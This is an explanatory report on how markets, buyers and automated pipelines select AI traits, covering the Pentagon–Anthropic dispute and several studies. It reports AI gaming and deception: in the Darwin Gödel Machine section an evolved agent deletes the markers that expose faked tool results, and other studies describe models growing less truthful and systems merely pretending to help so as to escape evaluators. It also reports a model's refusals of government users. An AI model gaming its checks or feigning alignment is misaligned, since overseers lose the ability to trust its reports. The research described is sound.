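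In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

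Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

### What the designation forbids

Neither law goes as far as Hegseth's announcement. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive national-security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets an agency refuse to buy from a supplier and bar its contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, government lawyers told the California court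 that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all commercial activity.

The scope of a ban largely determines how strongly the buyer selects among developers. Suppose Anthropic and a rival each sell 100 units a year. Of Anthropic's 100, the Pentagon buys 2, and its contractors buy 8 for defence work and 30 for all their other work. If the rival picks up every sale Anthropic loses, the results are as follows.

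| What the Pentagon does | Anthropic's sales | Rival's sales | Rival's sales relative to Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops buying | 98 | 102 | 1.04 times |
| Also bars Claude from defence contracts | 90 | 110 | 1.22 times |
| Makes contractors drop Anthropic entirely | 60 | 140 | 2.33 times |

These numbers are invented, but they show why contractors feared the announcement more than the Pentagon's own purchases would justify. A buyer with a small share of the market has little power over which developers grow, unless it can impose its criterion on other customers.

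### The arguments about safety and trust

The government argues that a developer that can influence its model's behavior can interfere with military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that the military would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He initially warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it couldn't, because it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a future version.

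Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, put the argument more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He objected that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a technology that missions depend on. A commander who relies on Claude does need to know in advance what it will refuse to do.

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company called the restrictions essential to its founding purpose, so its objection was moral as well as technical. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another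 supplier.

The government's worry about hidden changes deserves more weight than its lawyers gave it. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides when to install it, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. The government could have cited evidence that models recognise tests and behave better in them. But this problem affects every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Claude would also have been no easier to inspect if Anthropic had signed an "all lawful uses" clause.

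### Two courts, two accounts of the criterion

Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in California, where Judge Lin temporarily blocked it on March 26, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The company challenged the designation under the 2018 Act in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined to suspend it on April 8. The appeals court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

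Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Judge Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

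On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude from an overseas military operation then under way. Judge Lin had read the evidence on both points differently. The refusals she described occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object.

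The disagreement comes partly from differences in the laws' wording. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 Act refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. It focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", in a passage that CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.

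Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the Act to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the Act's list, which begins with sabotage and malicious functions.

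The two courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from much the same events. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company rejected a contract term (Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the reasoning at length). Responding to a similar argument, Judge Lin said that the same restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that the threats began after the dispute became public.

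This is a disagreement about what the Pentagon was selecting against. If it was restrictions, a developer who wants the Pentagon's business has to give them up, but if it was public criticism, a developer could keep similar restrictions by negotiating them quietly. Judge Lin thought the evidence plausibly showed that officials would have quietly made a deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public.

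On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

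### Did the Pentagon's choice select anything?

The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies stopped using Claude within days of Trump's order. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. Anthropic forecast that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

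That forecast describes what would have happened without Judge Lin's injunction, and Anthropic made it in support of its own lawsuit. By August the government was arguing that Anthropic's revenue had grown and that agencies had not yet terminated its federal contracts. Judge Lin answered that her injunction was the reason for this. News reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had even begun deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

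Whether rivals accepted the Pentagon's terms is less clear. Hegseth's remark about other vendors suggests that they did, but he was bargaining. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". If he was right, OpenAI had in substance given up the restrictions that Anthropic insisted on, which would support the majority's view that the contract term was the criterion. If the safety layer imposed real limits, Judge Lin's explanation looks more plausible. Her order doesn't set out OpenAI's terms, so it doesn't show which was the case.

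The effect on models is a separate matter, because Anthropic's terms of use are not part of Claude's training. Anthropic limits what Claude does in three ways:

- It trains the model to follow a written constitution, a set of principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom.
- It runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, its version for national-security customers, the safeguard only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.
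- It makes customers agree to a usage policy.

The two disputed restrictions were in the usage policy. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. If Amodei had signed the "all lawful uses" clause on February 27, the Pentagon would still have had the same model, with the same trained tendencies to help or refuse.

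The court record does not show that the dispute changed any model's trained dispositions. Judge Lin's order describes no model that Anthropic or a rival retrained because of it. The clearest policy change came before Hegseth's ultimatum, when Anthropic agreed in ordinary negotiation to drop most of its restrictions. Ordinary business may also have shaped models more than the dispute did. Anthropic had offered Claude Gov since March 2025, and Judge Lin attributed the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control to the agency's use of the commercial model instead of Claude Gov.

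Selection by contract terms could still change models' dispositions indirectly. If developers who insist on restrictions also tend to train more cautious models, a buyer who favours permissive terms will spread less cautious models without comparing how the models behave. This would be a correlated response, like the chattiness that voters spread on a leaderboard. Its size depends on how closely a developer's terms track its training, which may be weak for some traits. For example, OpenAI's newest model cheated less often than Anthropic's in Gray Swan's tests, so moving contracts from Anthropic to OpenAI would not obviously spread cheating.

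The appeals ruling gives developers a more direct incentive to train models that refuse less. The majority's reasons for upholding the exclusion included restrictions that Anthropic "encodes" into Claude, and on its reading a developer's motive for such restrictions is irrelevant. A developer who wants military contracts may conclude that a trained tendency to refuse is as commercially risky as a restrictive clause in a contract.

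### Audits as a different criterion

A government can also select by regulating developers, including those it doesn't buy from. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028, so there is no evidence yet of their effects.

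When the Pentagon demands unrestricted use, the first developer to agree can take contracts from those that refuse. An audit requirement instead sets a minimum standard for all large developers at once, so none gains an advantage by agreeing to weaker scrutiny. It also adds outside judgement to the release reviews that developers run themselves.

What such a law selects for will depend on what the auditors examine. Auditors who only check whether a company follows its own safety rules could pass a company with weak rules, and would reward companies more for keeping good records than for building good models. Auditors who test the models would put direct pressure on behaviour but, like developers, would face the problem that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. They would also need to test the versions that governments buy, because a developer could otherwise satisfy the auditors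 with its public model and the Pentagon with a different one.

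## Language-model agents in a market: selection for traits nobody chose

The Pentagon and Anthropic both knew which restrictions they were disputing, but in a market with many participants, a trait can spread or disappear without anyone thinking about it. Hendrycks and others expect competition among firms to select for harmful AI systems in this way, though their case is mostly theoretical. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a market small enough to observe traits spreading or disappearing in this way.

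### Twenty agents and two ways to go bankrupt

Each simulated market had 20 agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic question, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and the numbers changed each round. The researchers turned off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent could work step by step only by writing the steps in its reply.

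Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. The researchers compared three conditions:

- In the accuracy market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, and writing was free.
- In the token market, agents paid 1 unit for each token they wrote (a token is a word or part of a word), and wrong answers cost nothing.
- In the neutral condition there was no money, and the researchers removed two agents at random each round.

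In both markets, an agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left. Claude created its replacement's system prompt by rewriting, "with variation", the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In the neutral condition, the original prompt came from a random member of the population. The markets therefore met all three of Lewontin's conditions, while the neutral condition had variation and heredity, but prompts were copied at random.

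Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times. The table gives the averages.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The changes were statistically significant in both markets but not in the neutral condition. Accuracy in the token market fell by almost three quarters, although it had no effect on anyone's income.

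The final prompts show how this happened. In the accuracy market, they included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". In the token market, one prompt began "You are a silent calculator" and another included "Silence is mandatory". Claude usually gets such sums wrong if it doesn't write out its working.

The payment rules also show how strong the selection was. An agent in the accuracy market had to be right 80% of the time to break even, so the average agent was losing 215 units a round at the start. In the token market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens, and after 25 rounds the average agent was still losing 60 units a round. This suggests that even terser prompts would have kept spreading if the experiment had continued.

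### What happened without selection

Some of the rise from 37% to 94% may come from the rewriting of prompts rather than from selection. Claude wrote every new prompt, and it may tend to make instructions more elaborate no matter which agents survive. The neutral condition measures this tendency, because its agents inherited rewritten prompts but survived at random. Accuracy in this condition rose by 29 points. With only ten runs, this could be chance (p = 0.117), but Pilgrim and colleagues don't rule out a bias in the rewriting.

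It is therefore better to compare each market's final accuracy with the neutral condition's than with its own starting point. The accuracy market finished 27 points above the neutral condition, about half of its apparent gain of 57. The token market finished 57 points below, about twice its apparent loss of 27, because selection there had to overcome an upward drift in accuracy. Agents in the accuracy market also wrote more than those in the neutral condition, but this difference, unlike the other three, was small enough to be chance.

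The neutral condition probably overstates the drift in the accuracy market. It replaced two agents a round, almost exactly the token market's average of 1.99, but the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 on average. Prompts in the accuracy market were therefore rewritten far fewer times than those in the neutral condition, so selection may account for more than 27 points.

Pilgrim and colleagues also traced each agent's ancestry back to the 20 founders. Random removal alone eliminates some founding lines, so the neutral condition is again the right comparison. On average, 6.7 lines survived in the neutral condition, and the largest made up 32% of the final population. In the token market, which had the same turnover, only 1.3 lines survived and the largest made up 93%. All the final agents descended from a single founder in eight of the ten token runs and in none of the neutral ones. In the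 accuracy market, 5.1 lines survived, fewer than in the neutral condition even though the accuracy market had much lower turnover.

### Lande and Arnold's equation

Accuracy fell as a correlated response to selection on token use. The calculation for leaderboards dealt with selection on a single score. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, provided the framework that biologists use for several traits at once. Its central equation is

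Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation, and β lists the selection gradients. A selection gradient is the effect of a trait on relative success when the other measured traits stay constant. G is a table of heritable variation, with each trait's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere. For token use (trait 1) and accuracy (trait 2), the equation becomes:

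change in token use = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

change in accuracy = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

The token market did not reward accuracy, so β₂ is zero. Suppose that both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.82 and the gradient on token use is −1. Token use then falls by 1 and accuracy by 0.82, even though only token use is under selection.

Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, works through an example from Arnold's research on Californian garter snakes. Inland snakes have about 16 more body vertebrae and about 10 more tail vertebrae than coastal snakes. Using the equation with Arnold's estimate of G, Holsinger attributes 91% of the body difference to selection on the body itself, but only 51% of the tail difference to selection on the tail. The other 49% is a side effect of selection on the body. The calculation assumes that G stayed the same and that selection, rather than chance, separated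 the two groups.

Looking at the survivors can also give the wrong idea of what selection favoured. Holsinger describes 94 bugs collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them alive. The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than average, yet a larger thorax helped bugs survive when their other measurements were equal. Strong selection for small wings concealed this advantage, because bugs with small wings also tend to have small thoraxes.

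Pilgrim and colleagues found the correlation of 0.82 between average token use and average accuracy across 1,751 agents. It was nearly as high within the neutral condition (0.78), so selection didn't create it. The calculation above is only an illustration, because this correlation isn't a measured heritable covariance. A relationship between observed traits has a heritable part and a part that comes from circumstances. An agent's record depended on its prompt, the questions it faced and randomness in the model's replies. To isolate the heritable part, researchers would have to check how closely copies resembled their parents in both traits. Pilgrim and colleagues have published their data, so others could try this.

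### The rule as selector

No agent in the experiment could have been gaming the market, because the agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. Claude did not know the payment rule either when it rewrote the prompts. A bookkeeping rule selected among the varying prompts by profit. The experimenters wrote that rule and the rule for copying, and could have changed either, just as Spiegelman's team could change the mixture in the test tube.

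Nobody selected for wrong answers, but the experimenters can't have been surprised by them. They chose arithmetic because models are known to do better at it when they write out their steps. A company that pays for AI by the token may not know which useful traits it will lose along with the extra words.

An obvious remedy is to fine agents for wrong answers too, and the results allow a rough estimate of how large the fine must be. A careful agent that writes 443 tokens is right 94% of the time, while a terse one that writes 160 is right 10% of the time. The terse agent saves 283 units per answer but makes 84 more mistakes in every 100 answers, so a fine above 283/0.84, or about 337 units, would leave the careful agent better off. If the fine were 500 units, the buyer would have to check more than 67% of answers to have the same effect. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test a mixed market, but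 they point out that in many fields people can't check an agent's work or don't bother.

Markets can also select for useful work if payment depends on it. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a population in which agents grow rich by contributing to successful results, and richer agents survive longer and seed more of the new variants. In one run, the agents that carried out tasks left long lines of descendants, while those that planned or searched the literature left few.

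The arithmetic market is a demonstration, so we can't use it to estimate how often such a collapse would occur in practice. It used one model, one type of question and tiny populations, and the researchers adjusted some settings in a pilot. The agents didn't trade or communicate. No customer left a seller that was wrong nine times out of ten, though most real customers would. Selection changed only the prompts, not Claude's trained behaviour, so anyone could undo the damage by writing a better prompt.

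### Training models to win over an audience

An audience's choices can also change the models themselves. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for candidates and social-media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini from short biographies chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the version that the majority chose. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

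El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original version on new items, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for falsehoods and other harms. The table gives the results for text feedback. A model that had not improved with training would win 50% of the time.

| Task | Model | Wins against the original | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
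| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in campaign statements rose as well, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. These harms increased even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

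El and Zou's summary makes the results sound more dramatic. It reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The summary's election figures likewise combine one model's gain with the other's harms.

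Training didn't always increase disinformation. Llama's social-media posts contained less of it afterwards, even though audiences liked them better. Some results also changed when El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The models' average gains were about as large or larger, and populism and misleading sales pitches still increased, but disinformation in elections didn't rise on average.

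Real people shared at least some of the simulated audience's tastes. In a test of the sales descriptions, they preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. They said which description would make them more likely to buy, but didn't spend any money. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the harm.

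A developer can still keep its models out of such a contest. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

### When AI systems no longer need people

People decided what got copied in both experiments. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine what selection would favour if people had less control. Lo and Zhao haven't fitted the model to data on real AI systems.

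The model's AI population consists of lineages, each a family of AI instances with the same inherited policy. In each AI generation, which is one cycle of training and deployment, an instance either provides a service to people, which uses a share c of the resources it could have used to copy itself, or uses all of those resources for copying. Lo and Zhao call the first action aligned and the second self-directed. In each generation, with probability p, a failure hits the whole lineage at once, perhaps because of a flaw in its shared parameters. People may then restore the instances that have helped them, and a lineage may also be able to restore itself.

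Helping people in general gives a lineage no advantage over its rivals, because a more prosperous human population benefits them all. Preferential restoration does give it an advantage, and works like insurance. In the simplest case, people restore only aligned instances and the lineage can't restore itself. If a share f of its instances is aligned, a failure multiplies the lineage's size by hf and a normal generation multiplies it by m(1 − cf), where h and m are constants. Because growth compounds, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm:

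p log(hf) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − cf))

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), so f = p/c (or 1 if p > c). If 2% of generations bring a failure and providing the service reduces an instance's growth by 10%, selection favours a lineage in which 20% of instances are aligned. A lineage with no aligned instances would grow faster until the first failure wiped it out.

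A lineage that can restore itself needs this insurance less. With the same numbers, selection stops favouring any alignment once the lineage's own capacity for restoration reaches about 20% of the human capacity, however carefully people choose which instances to help. Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without better technology, because more instances then share a limited supply of human help.

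Lo and Zhao also assume that aligned activity helps the human population grow, that self-directed activity harms it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. If AI can outgrow humanity without human help, both populations keep growing as long as the aligned share stays above a certain threshold, but the human population eventually falls to zero if the share stays below it. Selection can therefore preserve some alignment but too little for people to survive. When human help depends on the size of the human population, chance can determine the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of failures, the aligned share passed the threshold within ten human generations in 52% of them.

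In the model, however, an AI population that can't restore itself at all can't drive humanity to extinction. As people become scarcer, they can repair fewer AI systems, so failures shrink the AI population and its harmful influence declines.

These conclusions depend heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. When Lo and Zhao drew values at random from illustrative ranges, the aligned share exceeded the threshold in only 2.4% of cases. That calculation leaves out ordinary payment for good service. Adding a reward worth 20% of an instance's normal output raised the figure to 36.4%. If the extra reward for aligned instances covers the cost of the service, selection favours full alignment even without failures. Customers already pay for AI services, so the calculation with rewards seems closer to present conditions. But customers pay for what they like, and the audiences in El and Zou's experiment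 often rewarded models that had become less truthful.

Penalties can also favour alignment while people control copying, but severe ones can favour systems that only pretend to be helpful. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, evaluators misjudge 10% of AI systems, real service reduces a system's copies by 10%, and a convincing pretence reduces them by 15%. A penalty that cuts the copies of apparently self-directed systems by 30% favours real service. A 90% cut favours pretence, because evaluators sometimes penalise a helpful system by mistake, while a pretender in the model always escapes the penalty.

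### How fast selection works

Alignment that people have established through control can disappear after control ends. Suppose serving people leaves aligned systems with 5% fewer successors per AI generation than self-directed ones, people help all AI systems equally, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. The ratio of aligned to self-directed systems is then multiplied by 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, every human generation. If there are initially 1,000 aligned systems for every self-directed one, there will be 77 after one human generation, 6 after two and fewer than one after three. After the first generation, about 99% of systems would still be aligned, and people might wrongly conclude that they had never needed the controls.

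The change can take much longer if people continue to favour aligned systems. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of such cases, the average aligned share stayed at 87% or more throughout the first human generation after control ended, then fell towards long-run values of between 20% and 48%. The median time to get close to those values ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. If a human generation is 25 years, the shortest median time is about 300 years.

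Selection in the arithmetic market took only 25 rounds, because talkative agents soon went bankrupt and copying a prompt takes almost no time. The long delays in Lo and Zhao's model therefore do not guarantee slow change in practice. Their companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), compares three kinds of evolution and finds that the speed of adaptation also depends on how variants arise. When learning is effective, populations adapt slowest if they rely on inherited variation alone, faster if individuals pass on what they have learned, and fastest if agents generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

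## The Darwin Gödel Machine and automated AI research: AI systems as selectors

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program. Benchmark scores largely determine which versions go on to produce new ones. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for an AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each new version on programming tasks instead.

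An agent here is a language model plus the software around it, such as its prompts, tools and workflow. The DGM edits only the software, not the language model, which was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment.

### One round, step by step

The DGM keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains a single simple one. Each round then goes as follows:

1. A fixed formula picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
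2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents attempt another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

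The tasks come from two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports from Python projects, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages.

Joining the archive is easy, so most of the selection happens in the choice of parents. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has n working offspring, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

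An agent with no offspring gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves half its tasks and 0.047 if it solves a fifth, so the better agent is at first about ten times as likely to reproduce. Once the better agent has nine working offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, and a weaker agent that still has none is about as likely to reproduce. This gives weaker agents a chance to produce useful descendants.

### Gains and ablations

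After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with a component removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always breeds from the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

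When the starting agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Self-improvement, where better agents make better changes, therefore accounts for only about 11 of the 30 points gained. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the full DGM cost about $22,000 to run and the version without self-improvement cost about $10,000. The archive mattered more than self-improvement, because without it one bad change handicapped all the later ones.

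The Polyglot gain also shrank on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored 14.2%, almost the same as before, but the best evolved agent scored 30.7% instead of 38.0%. Picking the highest scorer on 50 tasks had overstated the improvement, just as picking the best of many chatbots on a leaderboard does.

Some of the changes still helped when the agents ran on other models. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks when it ran on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini beat the starting agent by only about one point when it ran on either of two Claude models.

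### An agent that gamed its measure

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to reduce how often Claude falsely claimed to have run a test and made up the results. The agent's software recorded each real use of a tool with special markers. If those markers appeared in Claude's ordinary text, the scoring program counted them as a faked tool use.

One evolved agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly fixing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes by removing the markers. Claude could still invent results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them. Zhang and colleagues had instructed the agent not to change the markers and had hidden the scoring program from it. Agents gamed the score more often when the program was visible.

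Zhang and colleagues caught this by reading the code. A developer who looked only at the scores would have preferred the agent that hid the fault to the one that reduced it. People had written the criterion, but the agents could edit part of the code that measured whether they met it.

### Successors in 2026

The DGM's method of suggesting improvements was fixed and designed for coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents edit that method too. The new agents gave themselves lasting memory and records of past performance, and did about as well as the DGM on coding. They also learned to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and were right for 71% of new papers, compared with 63% for an existing hand-built reviewer. A version of the DGM that people had customised for the task reached 59%, but with only five runs of each system, this difference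 could be due to chance.

Other successors changed what counts as a good parent, or what the system can edit. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. A system called Self-Rewriting goes further than the DGM by changing the model itself. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026) describes how a model with 27 billion parameters edited those parameters directly. Its score on unfamiliar mathematics problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, but smaller models gained nothing or got worse.

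### Did people still do the selecting?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. They regard the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that AI development is "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. They emphasise that the machine's open-ended search improves its ability to write code as well as its benchmark scores.

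Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people set the benchmarks, so people still determined which agents succeeded. He contrasts the DGM with Tierra, a simulated world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody sets benchmarks for the programs in Tierra, and they have evolved parasitism and deception.

Boudry is right about the DGM. Its researchers chose the benchmarks and the formula for picking parents, and could have changed either or stopped the run. But setting the benchmark isn't enough to control selection. If someone replaced the 10 in the parent formula with zero, the first factor would be 0.5 for every agent, and benchmark scores would no longer affect which agents reproduced.

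The DGM's agents could not edit that formula, but *Hyperagents* describes preliminary experiments that tested letting the system improve its own method of choosing parents. Boudry's reply would fail for a system that could freely rewrite that method, even if people had written every test. The removal of the markers suggests a further problem, that an agent can change what a test measures without changing the test.

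### Handing over proposals and grading

A company might hand several parts of AI development to AI: proposing variants, grading them, writing the tests, and deciding what to train next. In the DGM, AI systems only proposed variants, and programs that people had written did the rest.

Leading developers have handed much of the work of proposing changes to AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and that agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. According to 虎嗅网, AI writes over 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes there involve little human interaction, which suggests that people still take part in most changes.

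Lines of code are a poor measure of progress in AI. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR tried to measure it better with benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had improved as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain. Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic, which commissioned METR's report, redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

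A developer who lets an AI system propose changes can still decide which ones to accept by their own criterion, just as Darwin's breeders selected among variations they hadn't created. But a system that considers ten changes and submits one has already done some of the selecting, using a test that nobody else may have seen. If three quarters of its proposals share a trait that the developer doesn't measure, about three quarters of the accepted ones will probably share it too.

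AI grading of a model's values goes back to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022. People wrote a short list of principles. A model criticised and revised its own answers using those principles, and then a model judged which of two answers followed them better. These judgements replaced human ratings of harmlessness in training, though people still rated helpfulness.

There is a strong financial reason to automate grading. In one analysis of self-improving systems cited by 虎嗅网, checking the changes accounted for 75% to 94% of the cost. As AI makes proposals cheaper, human grading will become a bigger bottleneck.

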